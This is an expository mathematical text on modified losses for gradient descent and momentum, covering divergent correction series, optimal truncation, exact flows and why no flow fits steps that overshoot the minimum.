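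The next position depends on w as well as θ, so it is not obvious that a function of θ alone could account for the movement. As Cattaneo and Shigida recount, Kovachki and Stuart had already proved that for small h there is an attracting set of states, on which w is determined by θ:

w = −g(θ)/(1−β) + h·k(θ)

Here k is a vector-valued function that also depends on h. A run that starts in this set stays in it, and the distance of any other run from the set shrinks at least by a constant factor at every step. Cattaneo and Shigida proved that k is the gradient of a function G. On the attracting set, momentum is therefore exactly plain gradient descent, with step size h/(1−β), on the modified loss

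L − hβ(1−β)G

The theorem assumes that the first three derivatives of L are bounded and that the third does not change infinitely fast.

Their proof builds k by repeatedly applying a map to a trial function until it stops changing. If the trial function has a symmetric Jacobian, so does its image, because the only matrix product in the calculation is between a symmetric matrix A and the inverse of I − A, which always commute. In gradient flow, by contrast, the products involve Hessians from different points of the path, which need not commute.

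The modified loss has the same critical points as L. At each of them, the Hessians of the two losses have the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, so a minimum with positive curvature in every direction stays a minimum and a saddle point stays a saddle point.

The loss θ²/2 illustrates the theorem and its limits. Take β = 0.5 and h = 0.05, so that η = 0.1. On the attracting set, w = −2.60θ and each step multiplies θ by 0.885, as gradient descent with step size 0.1 would on a modified loss of about 0.575θ². But most training code starts with w = 0, which is outside the set. The distance to the set then shrinks by a factor of 0.565 per step but never reaches zero. If the run starts from θ = 1, its later steps closely match gradient descent on the modified loss started from θ ≈ 1.20. The early steps cause a permanent displacement, which Cattaneo and Shigida show can be of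 order h in general.

They also show that a run starting with w = 0 is exactly gradient descent on a loss that changes from step to step but does not depend on where the run began, provided that h times the largest curvature is at most (1 − √β)². This limit is sharp. Above it, they find a parabola on which a run starting from θ = 1 lands exactly on zero at some step while still moving, whereas a run starting from θ = 0 stays there. At that step the two runs are at the same place but move differently, so no function of position can produce both moves.

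With β = 0.9, a common choice, the limit is about 0.0026. Momentum remains stable on a parabola until h times the curvature reaches 2(1 + β) = 3.8. The exact result therefore covers only a small fraction of the step sizes at which training with strong momentum is stable, and it excludes the edge of stability.

### The same run under two update rules

Cattaneo and Shigida also computed the modified loss of momentum term by term. Under the gradient descent rule, with step size h/(1−β), it begins

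L + βh‖g‖²/(2(1−β)²) + β(1+β)h²·gᵀHg/(2(1−β)⁴)

For θ²/2 with β = 0.5 and h = 0.05, adding these terms one at a time gives coefficients of θ² of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.565, approaching the exact 0.575. The series continues to any finite order. Up to a common factor, the adjusted coefficient of each tree is a polynomial in β. Cattaneo and Shigida identified this polynomial with a known quantity of a certain geometric solid and thereby proved that it does not depend on the root, so momentum satisfies the tree rule at every order.

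The result changes if we ask for gradient flow instead. Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization in Heavy-Ball Momentum Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the flow that tracks momentum to the first correction. After the early steps it is gradient flow, sped up by 1/(1−β), on

L + (1+β)h‖g‖²/(4(1−β)²)

At the same η, this penalty is (1+β)/(1−β) times as strong as that of plain gradient descent, or 19 times for β = 0.9. In a test of this prediction on the two-parameter product loss, runs started from (2.8, 3.4) with η = 0.01 and β = 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9. Every run reached the curve of minima, and those with larger β ended at points with smaller a² + b².

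For β = 0.9, the penalty is 4.75η‖g‖² under gradient flow and 4.5η‖g‖² under gradient descent. The difference of 0.25η‖g‖² is the (h/4)‖g‖² penalty of plain gradient descent with h = η. It comes from replacing discrete steps with a smooth path, not from momentum.

Cattaneo and Shigida give the second correction to the flow. Apart from a common factor of 1/(1−β)⁵, its adjusted coefficients are (1 + 4β + β²)/3 and (1 + 10β + β²)/6. These differ by (1−β)²/6, which is never zero, so beyond the first correction momentum does not in general follow gradient flow on any function. With the common factor restored, the asymmetry over one step is −(η³/6)(HT − TH), the same as for plain gradient descent with step size η, so momentum adds no asymmetry of its own.

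Strong momentum makes the non-gradient part of the second correction relatively small. At β = 0.9 the two adjusted coefficients are 1.803 and 1.802, so nearly all of the correction is the gradient of a multiple of gᵀHg. The rest is still not a gradient, and whether momentum has a modified loss at this order depends on whether we assume the loss acts through steps or through a flow.

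## Why the series diverges and where to stop it

With a single parameter, a modified loss exists at every order. For the parabola, the corrections add up to an exact modified loss as long as hλ is below 1. For almost every other loss, the series diverges at any step size, however small. The first few terms are still useful, and a theorem from the 1990s guarantees how accurate they can be.

### Convergent and asymptotic series

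A power series in the step size h converges at a given h if the error of its partial sums goes to zero as we add terms. It is asymptotic if, when we fix the number of terms and let h go to zero, the error shrinks faster than the highest power of h we kept.

A convergent series can be impractical to use. ThatsMaths' *Divergent Series Yield Valuable Results* (2019) gives Henri Poincaré's example of the series for e^(1000x), which converges for every x. At x = 1, its terms grow for the first thousand places, reaching more than 400 digits before they start to shrink.

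The opposite case is a series that diverges but is easy to use. Take

F(x) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ᵗ/(1 + xt) dt

Expanding 1/(1 + xt) in powers of xt and integrating term by term gives

1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − …

with coefficients n!. The expansion is valid only for t below 1/x, but the integral runs to infinity, and the series pays for this by diverging at every x except zero. At x = 0.1 the terms shrink until the tenth and eleventh, which are both about 0.00036, and then grow without limit. The thirty-first is 265. If we stop just before the smallest term, the sum is 0.91582, and the true value is 0.91563.

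This is optimal truncation. Its error depends on x, and adding terms cannot reduce it. The smallest error is about 0.02 at x = 0.2, about 0.0002 at x = 0.1, and about 0.00000001 at x = 0.05. Each halving of x roughly squares the error, which is how a quantity like e^(−1/x) behaves.

### The cubic loss

The loss L = −θ³/3, whose gradient descent step takes θ to θ + hθ², has a modified equation of this kind. Hairer and Lubich (2000), in *Asymptotic expansions and backward analysis for numerical integrators*, print a short computer program that produces the corrections, and its output begins

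dθ/dt = θ² − hθ³ + (3/2)h²θ⁴ − (8/3)h³θ⁵ + (31/6)h⁴θ⁶ − (157/15)h⁵θ⁷ + …

Dividing by θ² leaves a series in the single quantity hθ. The table gives its partial sums.

| Corrections | hθ = 0.1 | hθ = 0.5 | hθ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.915 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9123 | 0.542 | −1.167 |
| 4 | 0.9129 | 0.865 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.9127 | 0.538 | −6.467 |

At hθ = 0.1 the sums settle quickly, and each of the first three corrections improves the prediction. From θ = 1 with h = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves to 1.1. In the same time, the flow on L reaches 1.1111, and the flows with one, two and three corrections reach 1.0983, 1.1003 and 1.0999.

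The series is useless at hθ = 1, where gradient descent doubles θ in one step. With one correction, the flow leaves θ unchanged. With two, it sends θ to infinity about a quarter of the way through the step, and with three, it moves θ in the wrong direction.

A single run can move between columns of the table, because θ grows while h stays the same. Hairer and Lubich started from θ = 1 with h = 0.02, so hθ began at 0.02. They found that the truncated modified equations followed the Euler steps very closely even after time 1, when the flow on L reaches infinity. But at θ = 50, hθ is 1 and the corrections no longer help.

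The series diverges, but its first terms don't show this. From the fifth coefficient to the twelfth, each is close to −2 times the one before, with ratios between 1.93 and 2.08 in size. If that pattern continued, the series would converge whenever hθ was below one half. The proof that the series diverges comes from the theory of iterated functions.

Let x = hθ, so that a step takes x to x + x². Suppose a flow with velocity φ(x) makes this move in one unit of time. The flow also carries its own velocity along, which requires

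φ(x + x²) = (1 + 2x)·φ(x)

The only power series beginning with x² that satisfies this equation is x² − x³ + (3/2)x⁴ − …, the modified velocity. Mathematicians call it the iterative logarithm of x + x². *Julia's equation and differential transcendence* (Aschenbrenner and Bergweiler, 2013) cites a result about functions that begin z plus higher powers and are meromorphic in the whole complex plane, meaning that they are smooth there except for isolated points where they become infinite. The iterative logarithm of such a function converges only if the function has the form z/(1 − cz) for some constant c. Since x + x² does not have this form, the series diverges for every nonzero hθ.

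The growth is eventually factorial. *Analytic methods for obstruction to integrability in discrete dynamical systems* finds factorial growth in a closely related series for the map x(1 − x), which is the same map as x + x² with the sign of x reversed. The early terms can give even less sign of this growth than they do here. For the function e^z − 1, the coefficients of the iterative logarithm start at 1/2, −1/12, 1/48 and −1/180, and the sixth is only 1/6720 in size. Aschenbrenner notes in *Differential transcendence of iterative logarithms* that this series also has zero radius of convergence.

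### Complex step sizes near a minimum

The cubic loss has no minimum, but the series usually diverges near a minimum too. If a power series in h converges at some real h, it also converges at every complex h of smaller magnitude. To rule out convergence, we therefore only need to find complex step sizes arbitrarily close to zero at which the velocity the series should sum to cannot exist.

Take a polynomial loss of degree three or more in one parameter, with a minimum at θ = 0 and curvature λ there. Close to the minimum, a gradient descent step multiplies θ by about 1 − hλ. For any whole number k, we can choose a complex h for which

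(1 − hλ)ᵏ = 1

without 1 − hλ itself being 1. Suppose that a velocity with a convergent Taylor series around the minimum reproduces the steps at this h. A flow of that kind, with a nonzero rate at its resting point, becomes exactly exponential after a suitable change of coordinate. In the new coordinate u, one step multiplies u by exactly 1 − hλ, so k steps multiply it by 1 and bring every nearby point back to where it started.

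Gradient descent cannot return every θ to itself after k steps, because each step is a polynomial in θ of degree at least two, and k steps make a polynomial of degree at least 2ᵏ. So no such velocity exists at this step size.

The smallest step size that works for a given k has magnitude 2·sin(π/k)/λ. This is 2/λ for k = 2, the familiar stability threshold, 0.62/λ for k = 10 and 0.063/λ for k = 100, and it approaches zero as k grows. Every disc around h = 0 therefore contains step sizes at which the sum cannot exist, so the series cannot converge throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum for any range of h. This argument does not apply to the parabola, because there k steps do return every point to its starting place.

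The same obstacles appear in the formulas. Solving for the exact velocity in powers of θ involves dividing by (1 − hλ)ᵏ − 1 in the term with θᵏ⁺¹. Each term is well behaved near h = 0, but the range of h where this holds shrinks from one term to the next. Marmi and Carminati (2008), in *Linearization of germs*, studied how the change of coordinate depends on the multiplier, which here is 1 − hλ. They proved that this dependence has a Taylor series around any multiplier whose magnitude is not 1, and that the circle of multipliers with magnitude 1 is a natural boundary, meaning that the dependence cannot be extended across it. This circle passes through h = 0, where the series in h is centred.

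With several parameters, the problem also arises when one direction's multiplier equals a product of powers of the others. *Open problems in local discrete holomorphic dynamics* (2011) describes these equalities, called resonances, as more widespread than in one variable. Whether some function fits gradient descent exactly at a particular real step size is a separate question from whether the series converges to that function.

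### The best number of terms

In 1799 Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that someone ought to prove why series that first converge and then diverge still give good answers if we take few enough terms. Hairer and Lubich quote him at the start of their survey because such a proof exists for modified equations. *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* (Hairer and Lubich, 1997) gives one version and studies how truncating the "formal and usually divergent" series affects the match with the numerical solution. *Backward error analysis for numerical integrators* (Reich, 1996) gives a parallel proof with explicit constants. Reich credits the original result to Neishtadt and also cites Benettin and Giorgilli.

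The theorem has two assumptions, which for gradient descent concern g. The gradient must be analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. It must also stay below some bound M in size when each parameter moves by up to a distance R, in real or complex directions, from any point in the region where training takes place. Under these assumptions, Reich's version gives a truncation of the modified equation whose flow misses one gradient descent step by at most

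hM·e^(−c/h), with c about R/(8eM)

This truncation has about c/h terms, counting −g as the first. Halving the step size doubles the best number of terms and squares the exponential factor.

The proof treats the step size h as a complex variable and uses Cauchy's estimate. If an analytic function of h never exceeds B in size on a disc of radius r around zero, the coefficient of hᵏ in its power series is at most B/rᵏ in size, because that coefficient is the average, around the circle, of the function divided by hᵏ.

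Suppose we already have j terms of the velocity and know how large they are. For step sizes up to R/(2jM), the bounds on these terms keep the total velocity below jM. Over a time h the flow then moves by at most R/2, so it cannot leave the region where the bounds hold. The flow's position after one step is therefore an analytic function of h on a disc of radius R/(2jM), and Cauchy's estimate limits its coefficient of hʲ⁺¹ to (R/2)·(2jM/R)ʲ⁺¹. A gradient descent step has no term of that order, so the next correction has to cancel this coefficient exactly:

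|fⱼ| ≤ jM·(2jM/R)ʲ

The factor jʲ grows about as fast as a factorial. It appears because the disc has to shrink as the number of terms rises, since a velocity with more terms might carry the flow further in the same time. The estimate is only an upper bound, so it allows the series to diverge but doesn't prove that it does. For example, the parabola satisfies the bound and its series converges.

Now compare the flow with gradient descent after j terms. Their positions agree through the power hʲ by construction, so the gap between them begins at hʲ⁺¹. Applying Cauchy's estimate again, on a slightly smaller disc, Reich finds a gap of at most

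hM·(8jhM/R)ʲ

As j increases, the larger exponent shrinks the bound, but the number inside the brackets grows. The bound is smallest at j = R/(8eMh), where the bracket equals 1/e and the bound equals hM·e⁻ʲ. Beyond that point, each extra term makes the bound larger.

These are errors in one step. Over a long run, earlier errors can grow at a rate set by K, a bound on how fast the modified velocity changes with position. Reich shows that the total error stays exponentially small until a time of about c/(2Kh), which increases as the step size h shrinks.

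The constants are very conservative. For the cubic loss at θ = 1, the size of g within a distance R is at most (1 + R)², so R/M is largest at R = 1, where it equals 1/4 and gives c = 0.0115. With h = 0.1, the recommended number of terms is 0.115, less than one, yet the table shows that at least five corrections improve the velocity at this step size. The theorem explains how the best number of terms scales with h, but the actual number for a particular loss can be far higher than the theorem recommends.

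### What this means for neural networks

Most derivations in machine learning use only one correction and do not need the theorem. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) assumes that its initial Taylor expansion converges and that the step size is small enough to neglect the higher terms. The first assumption is stronger than necessary. If L has enough bounded derivatives, the modified loss has an error of order h³ per step, whether or not any series converges. But the order of the error alone does not determine the range of step sizes over which the correction helps.

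Barrett and Dherin took such a limit from the theorem of 1997. They place the useful range below

h₀ = CR/M

where M bounds the gradient in a ball of radius R around the starting point and C depends only on the numerical method. They call step sizes below h₀ the moderate regime, and identify its upper end with the step size at which the best truncation contains the first correction and nothing more. Calculating h₀, they write, is difficult in general, and they did not attempt it. Their reason for thinking that ordinary learning rates are moderate is that their experiments came out as the first correction predicts.

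Cauchy's estimate, applied to the gradient, implies that the sharpness λ is at most M/R, so h₀ is at most C/λ. Reich's constant is C = 1/(8e), or about 0.046, so the theorem's guarantee ends by the time hλ reaches 0.046. At that value, the first correction changes the velocity by only about 2% in the sharpest direction. The edge of stability is at a value of hλ more than forty times larger.

The correction evidently helps over a much wider range than this. For the two-parameter loss (1 − ab)²/2 at the point (2, 1), the best choice of R gives R/M of about 0.073 and a threshold of about 0.0034, yet the modified loss was still a clear improvement at h = 0.05. This supports using the first correction at such a step size, but it does not locate h₀ or show that the guaranteed range is wider, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

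The calculation is much harder for a real network. M is the largest value of the gradient over a ball in a space with millions of complex dimensions, and R has to be chosen to make R/M as large as possible. The theorem compares one step at a time, so the calculation has to be repeated at every point along the path. A bound around the starting point covers only the beginning of training, and the sharpness typically rises after that, which lowers the threshold.

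The theorem gives the best truncation as a flow that is exponentially close to the steps. Barrett and Dherin also describe it as a gradient flow, but with more than one parameter, it is usually not the gradient flow of any loss once it includes the second correction. If we require a loss, we can normally keep only the first correction, even at step sizes so small that the best flow would use dozens of terms.

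The other difficulty is the assumption that g is analytic. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As a function of the weights, the loss of such a network consists of smooth pieces joined along creases, which occur wherever some unit's input passes through zero on some training example. The gradient jumps at a crease, so it is not analytic in any region that contains one.

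The theory still works for steps that stay within a single piece, where a squared-error loss is a polynomial in the weights and the theorem applies. When a step crosses a crease, gradient descent uses the old gradient for the whole step, while the flow switches to the new one partway through, so the two can differ by up to h times the size of the jump in the gradient. Corrections calculated from derivatives on either side do not include the jump, so they cannot remove this gap. A single crossing can therefore leave an error of order h, the same order as the total error of the uncorrected flow.

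The practical effect may be small, because the loss averages over the training examples, which divides the jump from one example's crease by the number of examples. However, a large network has many creases, and a long run can cross many of them. The total effect is in any case not exponentially small in 1/h, so Barrett and Dherin's threshold has no direct meaning for a ReLU network.

Smooth units avoid the creases but still limit R. For example, tanh is analytic for all real inputs but becomes infinite at the imaginary inputs ±iπ/2. R must be small enough that no complex weight change of that size can bring any unit's input to one of these points, and the bound M grows rapidly as R approaches that limit. Larger inputs to the network reduce the permitted R, because the same weight change then shifts the unit's input further.

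## Whether a function can fit gradient descent exactly, and how many can

For most losses the correction series diverges at every step size, but this does not prove that no function can fit gradient descent exactly, because the series can diverge even when an exact fit exists. Where the series converges, its sum is a velocity whose flow passes through every gradient descent step, as on the parabola. So if no such velocity exists, the series must diverge. Gelfreich and Vieiro (2026) reason this way in *Discrete averaging for discrete time dynamical systems*. A map close to the identity, such as one small step of gradient descent, generally matches no flow exactly, and they infer that the usual constructions of an approximating flow typically lead to divergent series.

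### An exact fit for the cubic loss

For the cubic loss L = −θ³/3, the series diverges for every nonzero hθ. Any velocity v that fits the steps must still obey the rule behind that proof, written here in terms of θ:

v(θ + hθ²) = (1 + 2hθ)·v(θ)

This lets us calculate v without summing the whole series. We run gradient descent backwards from the point of interest until hθ is small, use the first few terms of the series there, and carry the result forward with the rule. Starting from hθ = 1, ten backward steps reach hθ = 0.110, where the series gives v = 0.905θ². Carrying this forward gives v = 0.567θ² at hθ = 1. The same procedure gives v = 0.703θ² at hθ = 0.5. The partial sums of the series do not converge to either value.

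Further backward steps change only the later digits, and a classical theorem guarantees that the limit fits exactly. Eynard-Bontemps and Navas (2026) recall the theorem in *How (not) to prove (un)distortion for diffeomorphisms of one-manifolds* for maps of an interval that includes one of its endpoints. If such a map is smooth, has a smooth inverse and leaves only that endpoint in place, then exactly one continuously differentiable velocity produces it when followed for one unit of time. A gradient descent step on the cubic loss is such a map for θ ≥ 0. Since a continuous velocity in one parameter is always the negative gradient of some loss, a single modified loss fits every run from a positive start, and its Taylor series at zero is the divergent series.

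Exact fits also exist near an ordinary minimum. Take a one-parameter analytic loss with a minimum at θ = 0 and curvature λ there, let hλ be between 0 and 1, and write m for 1 − hλ. After n steps, the position θₙ has shrunk roughly in proportion to mⁿ, and the ratio θₙ/mⁿ approaches a limit A(θ) that depends on the starting point. Starting one step later multiplies A by exactly m. The velocity

v = (ln m/h)·A/A′

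makes A decay at a constant rate, so that A also shrinks by the factor m in time h, and the flow lands on every step. Karlin and McGregor (1968), in *Embedding iterates of analytic functions with two fixed points into continuous groups*, credit this result to Koenigs in 1884 and outline a proof.

The velocity v is analytic in θ, so a very close fit exists near the minimum at every real step size below 1/λ. The series still diverges near the minimum for polynomial losses of degree three or more, because the fits at different step sizes do not combine into one power series around h = 0.

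### Many functions share one series

The series also does not determine a unique function. Adding e^(−c/h)·K(θ) to any modified loss, where c is positive and K is any nonzero function, gives a different loss with the same series. As h goes to zero, the added term shrinks faster than every power of h, so it contributes zero to every coefficient. With c = 1, the factor e^(−c/h) is about 0.000045 at h = 0.1 and about 0.000000002 at h = 0.05.

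Some extra conditions do single out one function. Borel summation is the standard method for series whose coefficients grow like n!. It divides the n-th coefficient by n!, which usually makes the series converge, sums the result to a function B(t), and then computes

F(x) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ᵗ·B(xt) dt

The integral of e⁻ᵗtⁿ is n!, so this last step restores the factor that the first step removed. Dividing the nth coefficient of the series 1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + … by n! gives 1 − t + t² − t³ + …, which sums to 1/(1 + t). Borel summation then returns the integral of e⁻ᵗ/(1 + xt), the function the series came from.

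Watson's theorem gives conditions under which this answer is the only possible one. The function must be analytic for small complex x in a wedge that extends more than 90° on each side of the positive axis. Throughout the wedge, cutting the series off before the xⁿ term must leave an error of at most C·Aⁿ·n!·|x|ⁿ, with the same constants C and A for every n. At most one function with a given series can meet both conditions. Adding e^(−1/x) to that function would break the error bound, because this term has size 1 on the imaginary axis, however small x is, and just beyond the axis it grows without limit as x shrinks to 0.

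For the minimum with curvature λ, a wedge this wide in the step size h would cross the circle |1 − hλ| = 1, which Marmi and Carminati identified as a natural boundary. Nevanlinna's refinement of Watson's theorem requires the function to be analytic only in a disc that touches the imaginary axis at zero, such as the disc of step sizes with |1 − hλ| < 1. Uniqueness would follow if the factorial error bound held throughout such a disc. However, this is a condition on how the modified loss varies with h, including complex h. A training run has one real step size, so its trajectory cannot be used to check whether a candidate meets the condition.

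A more practical kind of freedom appears as soon as we truncate the series. Oliver and Vasylkevych (2012), in *A new construction of modified equations for variational integrators*, remark that "Modified equations are clearly not unique", because we can use the modified equation itself to replace one expression in a correction by another. For gradient descent, the gradient changes along the flow at the rate dg/dt = −Hg, up to terms of order h. We can therefore replace the correction −(h/2)Hg by (h/2)·dg/dt, which leads to

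dθ/dt = −(I − hH/2)⁻¹g

This equation has an error of order h³ per step, the same order as the usual first correction, which is gradient flow on L + (h/4)‖g‖². On the parabola with hλ = 0.5, the exact decay rate ρ satisfies hρ = 0.693. This equation gives 0.667, which is closer than the first correction's 0.625. But its h² term, −H²g/4, is not a gradient for most losses, so the equation usually has no modified loss.

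Oliver and Vasylkevych met the same difficulty with the implicit midpoint rule applied to a wave equation. The standard modified equation multiplies the motion of a wave with wave number k by 1 − h²k²/12, which creates fast oscillations that the numerical method does not have. Removing them by simple substitution generally destroys the Hamiltonian structure, so Oliver and Vasylkevych changed coordinates instead. They obtained a family of modified equations with two free constants, and every equation in the family conserves an energy.

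### Infinitely many exact losses for the parabola

None of this freedom has to cost any accuracy. For the loss L = λθ²/2, with m = 1 − hλ between 0 and 1 and θ positive, consider the velocity

v(θ) = θ·ln m / (h·(1 + ε·cos(2π·ln θ/ln m)))

where ε is any number between −1 and 1. To follow its flow, let s = ln θ/ln m, so that θ = mˢ. One step of gradient descent multiplies θ by m, which adds exactly 1 to s. Under the flow, s changes at the rate

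ds/dt = 1/(h·(1 + ε·cos 2πs))

The time the flow takes to move from s to s + 1 is therefore the integral of h·(1 + ε·cos 2πs) over one full period of the cosine. The cosine term integrates to zero, which leaves h. The flow therefore takes θ to mθ in time h from every starting point and for every ε.

With λ = 1 and h = 0.5, m is 0.5. Starting from θ = 1, the flows with ε = 0 and ε = 0.5 both reach 0.5 at time 0.5 and 0.25 at time 1, and they differ only between steps. A quarter of the way through the first step, the first is at 0.841 and the second at 0.884. Gradient descent has no position at that moment, so a record of a run cannot be used to choose between the flows.

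Each velocity is minus the slope of a loss that falls steadily towards θ = 0, so infinitely many modified losses fit every run exactly. Any continuous function of s that has period 1, averages to zero and keeps the denominator positive can replace the cosine. The same construction works for the cubic loss, with s as the time along the smooth flow, measured in steps.

Only ε = 0 gives a velocity that is differentiable at the minimum. For any other ε, the ratio v/θ keeps oscillating between ln m/(h(1 + ε)) and ln m/(h(1 − ε)) as θ approaches zero, so the loss has no second derivative there. More generally, if a velocity fits every run exactly and is differentiable at zero, v/θ must be constant. An exact fit satisfies v(mθ) = m·v(θ), so v/θ has the same value at θ, mθ, m²θ and so on. These values must approach the derivative at zero, and since they are all equal, each one equals that derivative.

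The choice therefore depends on smoothness, not on fit. The smoothness condition applies at θ = 0, which gradient descent approaches but never reaches when m is between 0 and 1.

### Two stationary points

Requiring smoothness determines one velocity near each stationary point, but with two stationary points the two velocities can differ. The loss L = (θ² − 1)²/4 has a maximum at 0 and a minimum at 1. If h is below 1/2, gradient descent from any start between them moves towards 1 at every step without overshooting. Of the velocities that fit these steps, one is differentiable at the maximum and one at the minimum. Each extends over the whole open interval between the two points.

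Eynard-Bontemps and Navas explain how to compare two such velocities using the time each one's flow takes to get from a reference point to θ. Both times increase by h at every gradient descent step, but they can increase at different rates within a step. The relation between the two times, up to a constant shift, is the Mather invariant of the map. A single continuously differentiable velocity fits the whole closed interval if and only if this relation is a constant shift, which it is not for a typical map.

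Karlin and McGregor considered maps that take the segment between an attracting fixed point and a repelling one onto itself. For a large class of functions that includes every polynomial, they proved that an analytic flow over the whole closed segment exists only if the map is a ratio of two linear functions. The gradient descent step here, θ + h(θ − θ³), is a cubic, so no analytic flow fits it. Requiring only one continuous derivative does not help, because the two local velocities are already analytic between the stationary points, and if they agreed, they would form a single analytic velocity on the closed segment.

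In the cosine example, the velocity chosen at the maximum gives a fit that oscillates near the minimum. The fit still reproduces every run between the two points exactly. Its loss has a slope everywhere but no second derivative at θ = 1.

A smooth velocity can come extremely close on the whole segment. Gelfreich and Vieiro (2024), in *On exponentially accurate approximation of a near the identity map*, give one explicitly, using only the positions that gradient descent visits. In the notation for training it is

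(Δ₁ − Δ₂/2 + Δ₃/3 − … ± Δₖ/k)/h

Here Δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ is the first difference of the positions, Δ₂ = θ₂ − 2θ₁ + θ₀ is the difference of two successive first differences, and so on. For an analytic gradient and a good choice of k, the error in one step is exponentially small in 1/h. On the parabola, the formula reproduces the truncated logarithm series. On other losses, it generally differs from the truncated modified equation, although both have the same terms up to the chosen order. Even among smooth functions, more than one has an exponentially small one-step error.

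### Several parameters

With several parameters, an exact flow can exist when an exact loss does not. Near a stationary point, a gradient descent step multiplies a small displacement along each eigenvector of H by 1 − hλ. Zhang (2014), in *The embedding flows of C^∞ hyperbolic diffeomorphisms*, proved that a smooth flow reproduces a smooth map near a fixed point if all these factors are positive and none equals 1. Gradient descent meets these conditions when no eigenvalue λ is zero and every hλ is below 1. If some hλ exceeds 1, the steps overshoot, and a smooth flow usually cannot reproduce them. The theorem does not cover a loss with a whole curve of minima, such as (1 − ab)²/2, because λ is zero along the curve. Zhang lists as an open question which maps with factors of size 1 come from a smooth flow.

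The following loss satisfies the conditions of the theorem but still has no smooth modified loss:

L(x,y) = x²/2 + 0.2y² + x²y/2

With h = 0.5, one step takes x to 0.5x − 0.5xy and y to 0.8y − 0.25x². A smooth velocity that reproduces these steps must match them power by power in x and y. The linear terms have to be −1.386x and −0.446y, because the steps multiply x by 0.5 and y by 0.8. Solving for the quadratic terms then gives

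dx/dt = −1.386x − 2.231xy + …

dy/dt = −0.446y − 1.057x² + …

If this were minus the gradient of a loss, the first line would change with y at the same rate as the second changes with x, but the rates are −2.231x and −2.115x. So no loss with three continuous derivatives fits gradient descent exactly near this minimum at h = 0.5, although a smooth flow does. The earlier symmetry test applied to one coefficient in a power series in h and left open whether some loss outside the series might fit at a particular step size. This calculation does not use the series, so it excludes every sufficiently smooth loss at h = 0.5, but not losses that are rougher at the minimum, like the oscillating ones on the parabola.

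Over larger regions, maps rarely come from a flow. Palis proved in *Vector fields generate few diffeomorphisms* (1974) that typical smooth maps with smooth inverses do not come from following any velocity for a fixed time. "Typical" is meant topologically here and does not translate directly into a probability. The maps that do come from a flow are few in the way rational numbers are few among real numbers, and they can still lie close to every map in a region.

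*Local density of diffeomorphisms with large centralizers* (2007) contains a result of this second kind. On any closed surface, there is an open set of maps that can each be turned into one that a smooth flow produces by an arbitrarily small change. For a dense subset of these maps, the change is needed only near the attracting and repelling fixed points. Neither theorem settles the case of gradient descent, because its steps are a very special class of maps with symmetric Jacobians. But together they show why an exact flow can fail to exist while an excellent approximate one is easy to find.

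### A loss that changes during the step

All these obstructions require the velocity to depend only on position. If the loss may also depend on time, an exact fit always exists for small enough steps, and we can write it down.

Suppose hλ is below 1 for every eigenvalue of H throughout the region. Let gradient descent move in a straight line during each step, so that at time s after the start of the step it is at φ = θ − s·g(θ), with velocity −g(θ). No two starting points reach the same φ at the same s. We can therefore define a function of φ by

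Fₛ(φ) = L(θ) − (s/2)‖g(θ)‖²

where θ is the starting point whose step passes through φ at time s. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives (I − sH)∇Fₛ = (I − sH)g. The gradient of Fₛ at φ is therefore g(θ), and the straight path is gradient flow on Fₛ at every moment. When the next step begins, s returns to zero and the function returns to L.

For the loss θ²/2 with h = 0.5, Fₛ is φ²/(2(1 − s)). Its coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1 during each step, and its average over the step is 0.693, the coefficient of the exact modified loss. For a general loss and small s,

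Fₛ = L + (s/2)‖g‖² + terms of order s²

The average of this over a step is L + (h/4)‖g‖², the modified loss of Barrett and Dherin, so their loss is the time average of one that fits exactly. Averaging works to first order, but following a sequence of different losses differs from following their average at order h². In general, that difference is not a gradient, which is another way to see why the second correction has no loss.

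We can make the time dependence much weaker if we don't require the velocity to be a gradient. Moan and Niesen (2014), in *On an asymptotic method for computing the modified energy for symplectic methods*, restate a theorem of Moan's that covers any analytic one-step method, including gradient descent with an analytic gradient. For small h, there is a velocity whose flow passes through every step exactly. It is the sum of the original velocity, a correction that depends only on position, and a remainder that repeats with period h and is exponentially small in 1/h. The proof starts with a velocity that interpolates the steps and varies smoothly in time, then changes coordinates to remove nearly all of the time dependence.

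Moan and Niesen also measured the effect of the remainder in mechanical systems, where symplectic methods have a modified energy that would stay constant if the remainder were zero. They simulated a pendulum up to time 100, using 120-digit arithmetic so that rounding errors would not hide any drift in this energy. The modified energy did drift, and the drift shrank as h decreased, in line with the exponential formula.

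Even an exact fit of this kind is not unique. *Continuous averaging in dynamical systems* gives a related theorem for representing an analytic map by a time-periodic analytic velocity. Many different velocities can represent the same map.

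## Large steps, oscillation and the rival continuous models

The exact fits near a minimum all required hλ < 1. Once hλ exceeds 1, a gradient descent step jumps over the minimum, and several models of training as a flow fail at the same threshold.

### Jumps and cycles

On the parabola λθ²/2 with hλ = 1.5, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so a run from θ = 1 goes to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. A flow through these points would have to cross θ = 0 moving left during the first step and moving right during the second. An autonomous flow has only one velocity at each position, so it cannot do both. Gradient flow on L and its corrected versions do not cross θ = 0, because their velocity is zero at the minimum.

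A velocity that changes with time cannot reproduce these steps either. Runs from 1 and 0.5 move to −0.5 and −0.25, which reverses their order. Two solutions of the same smooth differential equation on a line would have to meet to change order, and solutions that meet never separate. With several parameters, any smooth flow, even a time-dependent one, has a Jacobian with a positive determinant. The Jacobian of a gradient descent step is I − hH, whose determinant is negative wherever an odd number of eigenvalues of H exceed 1/h.

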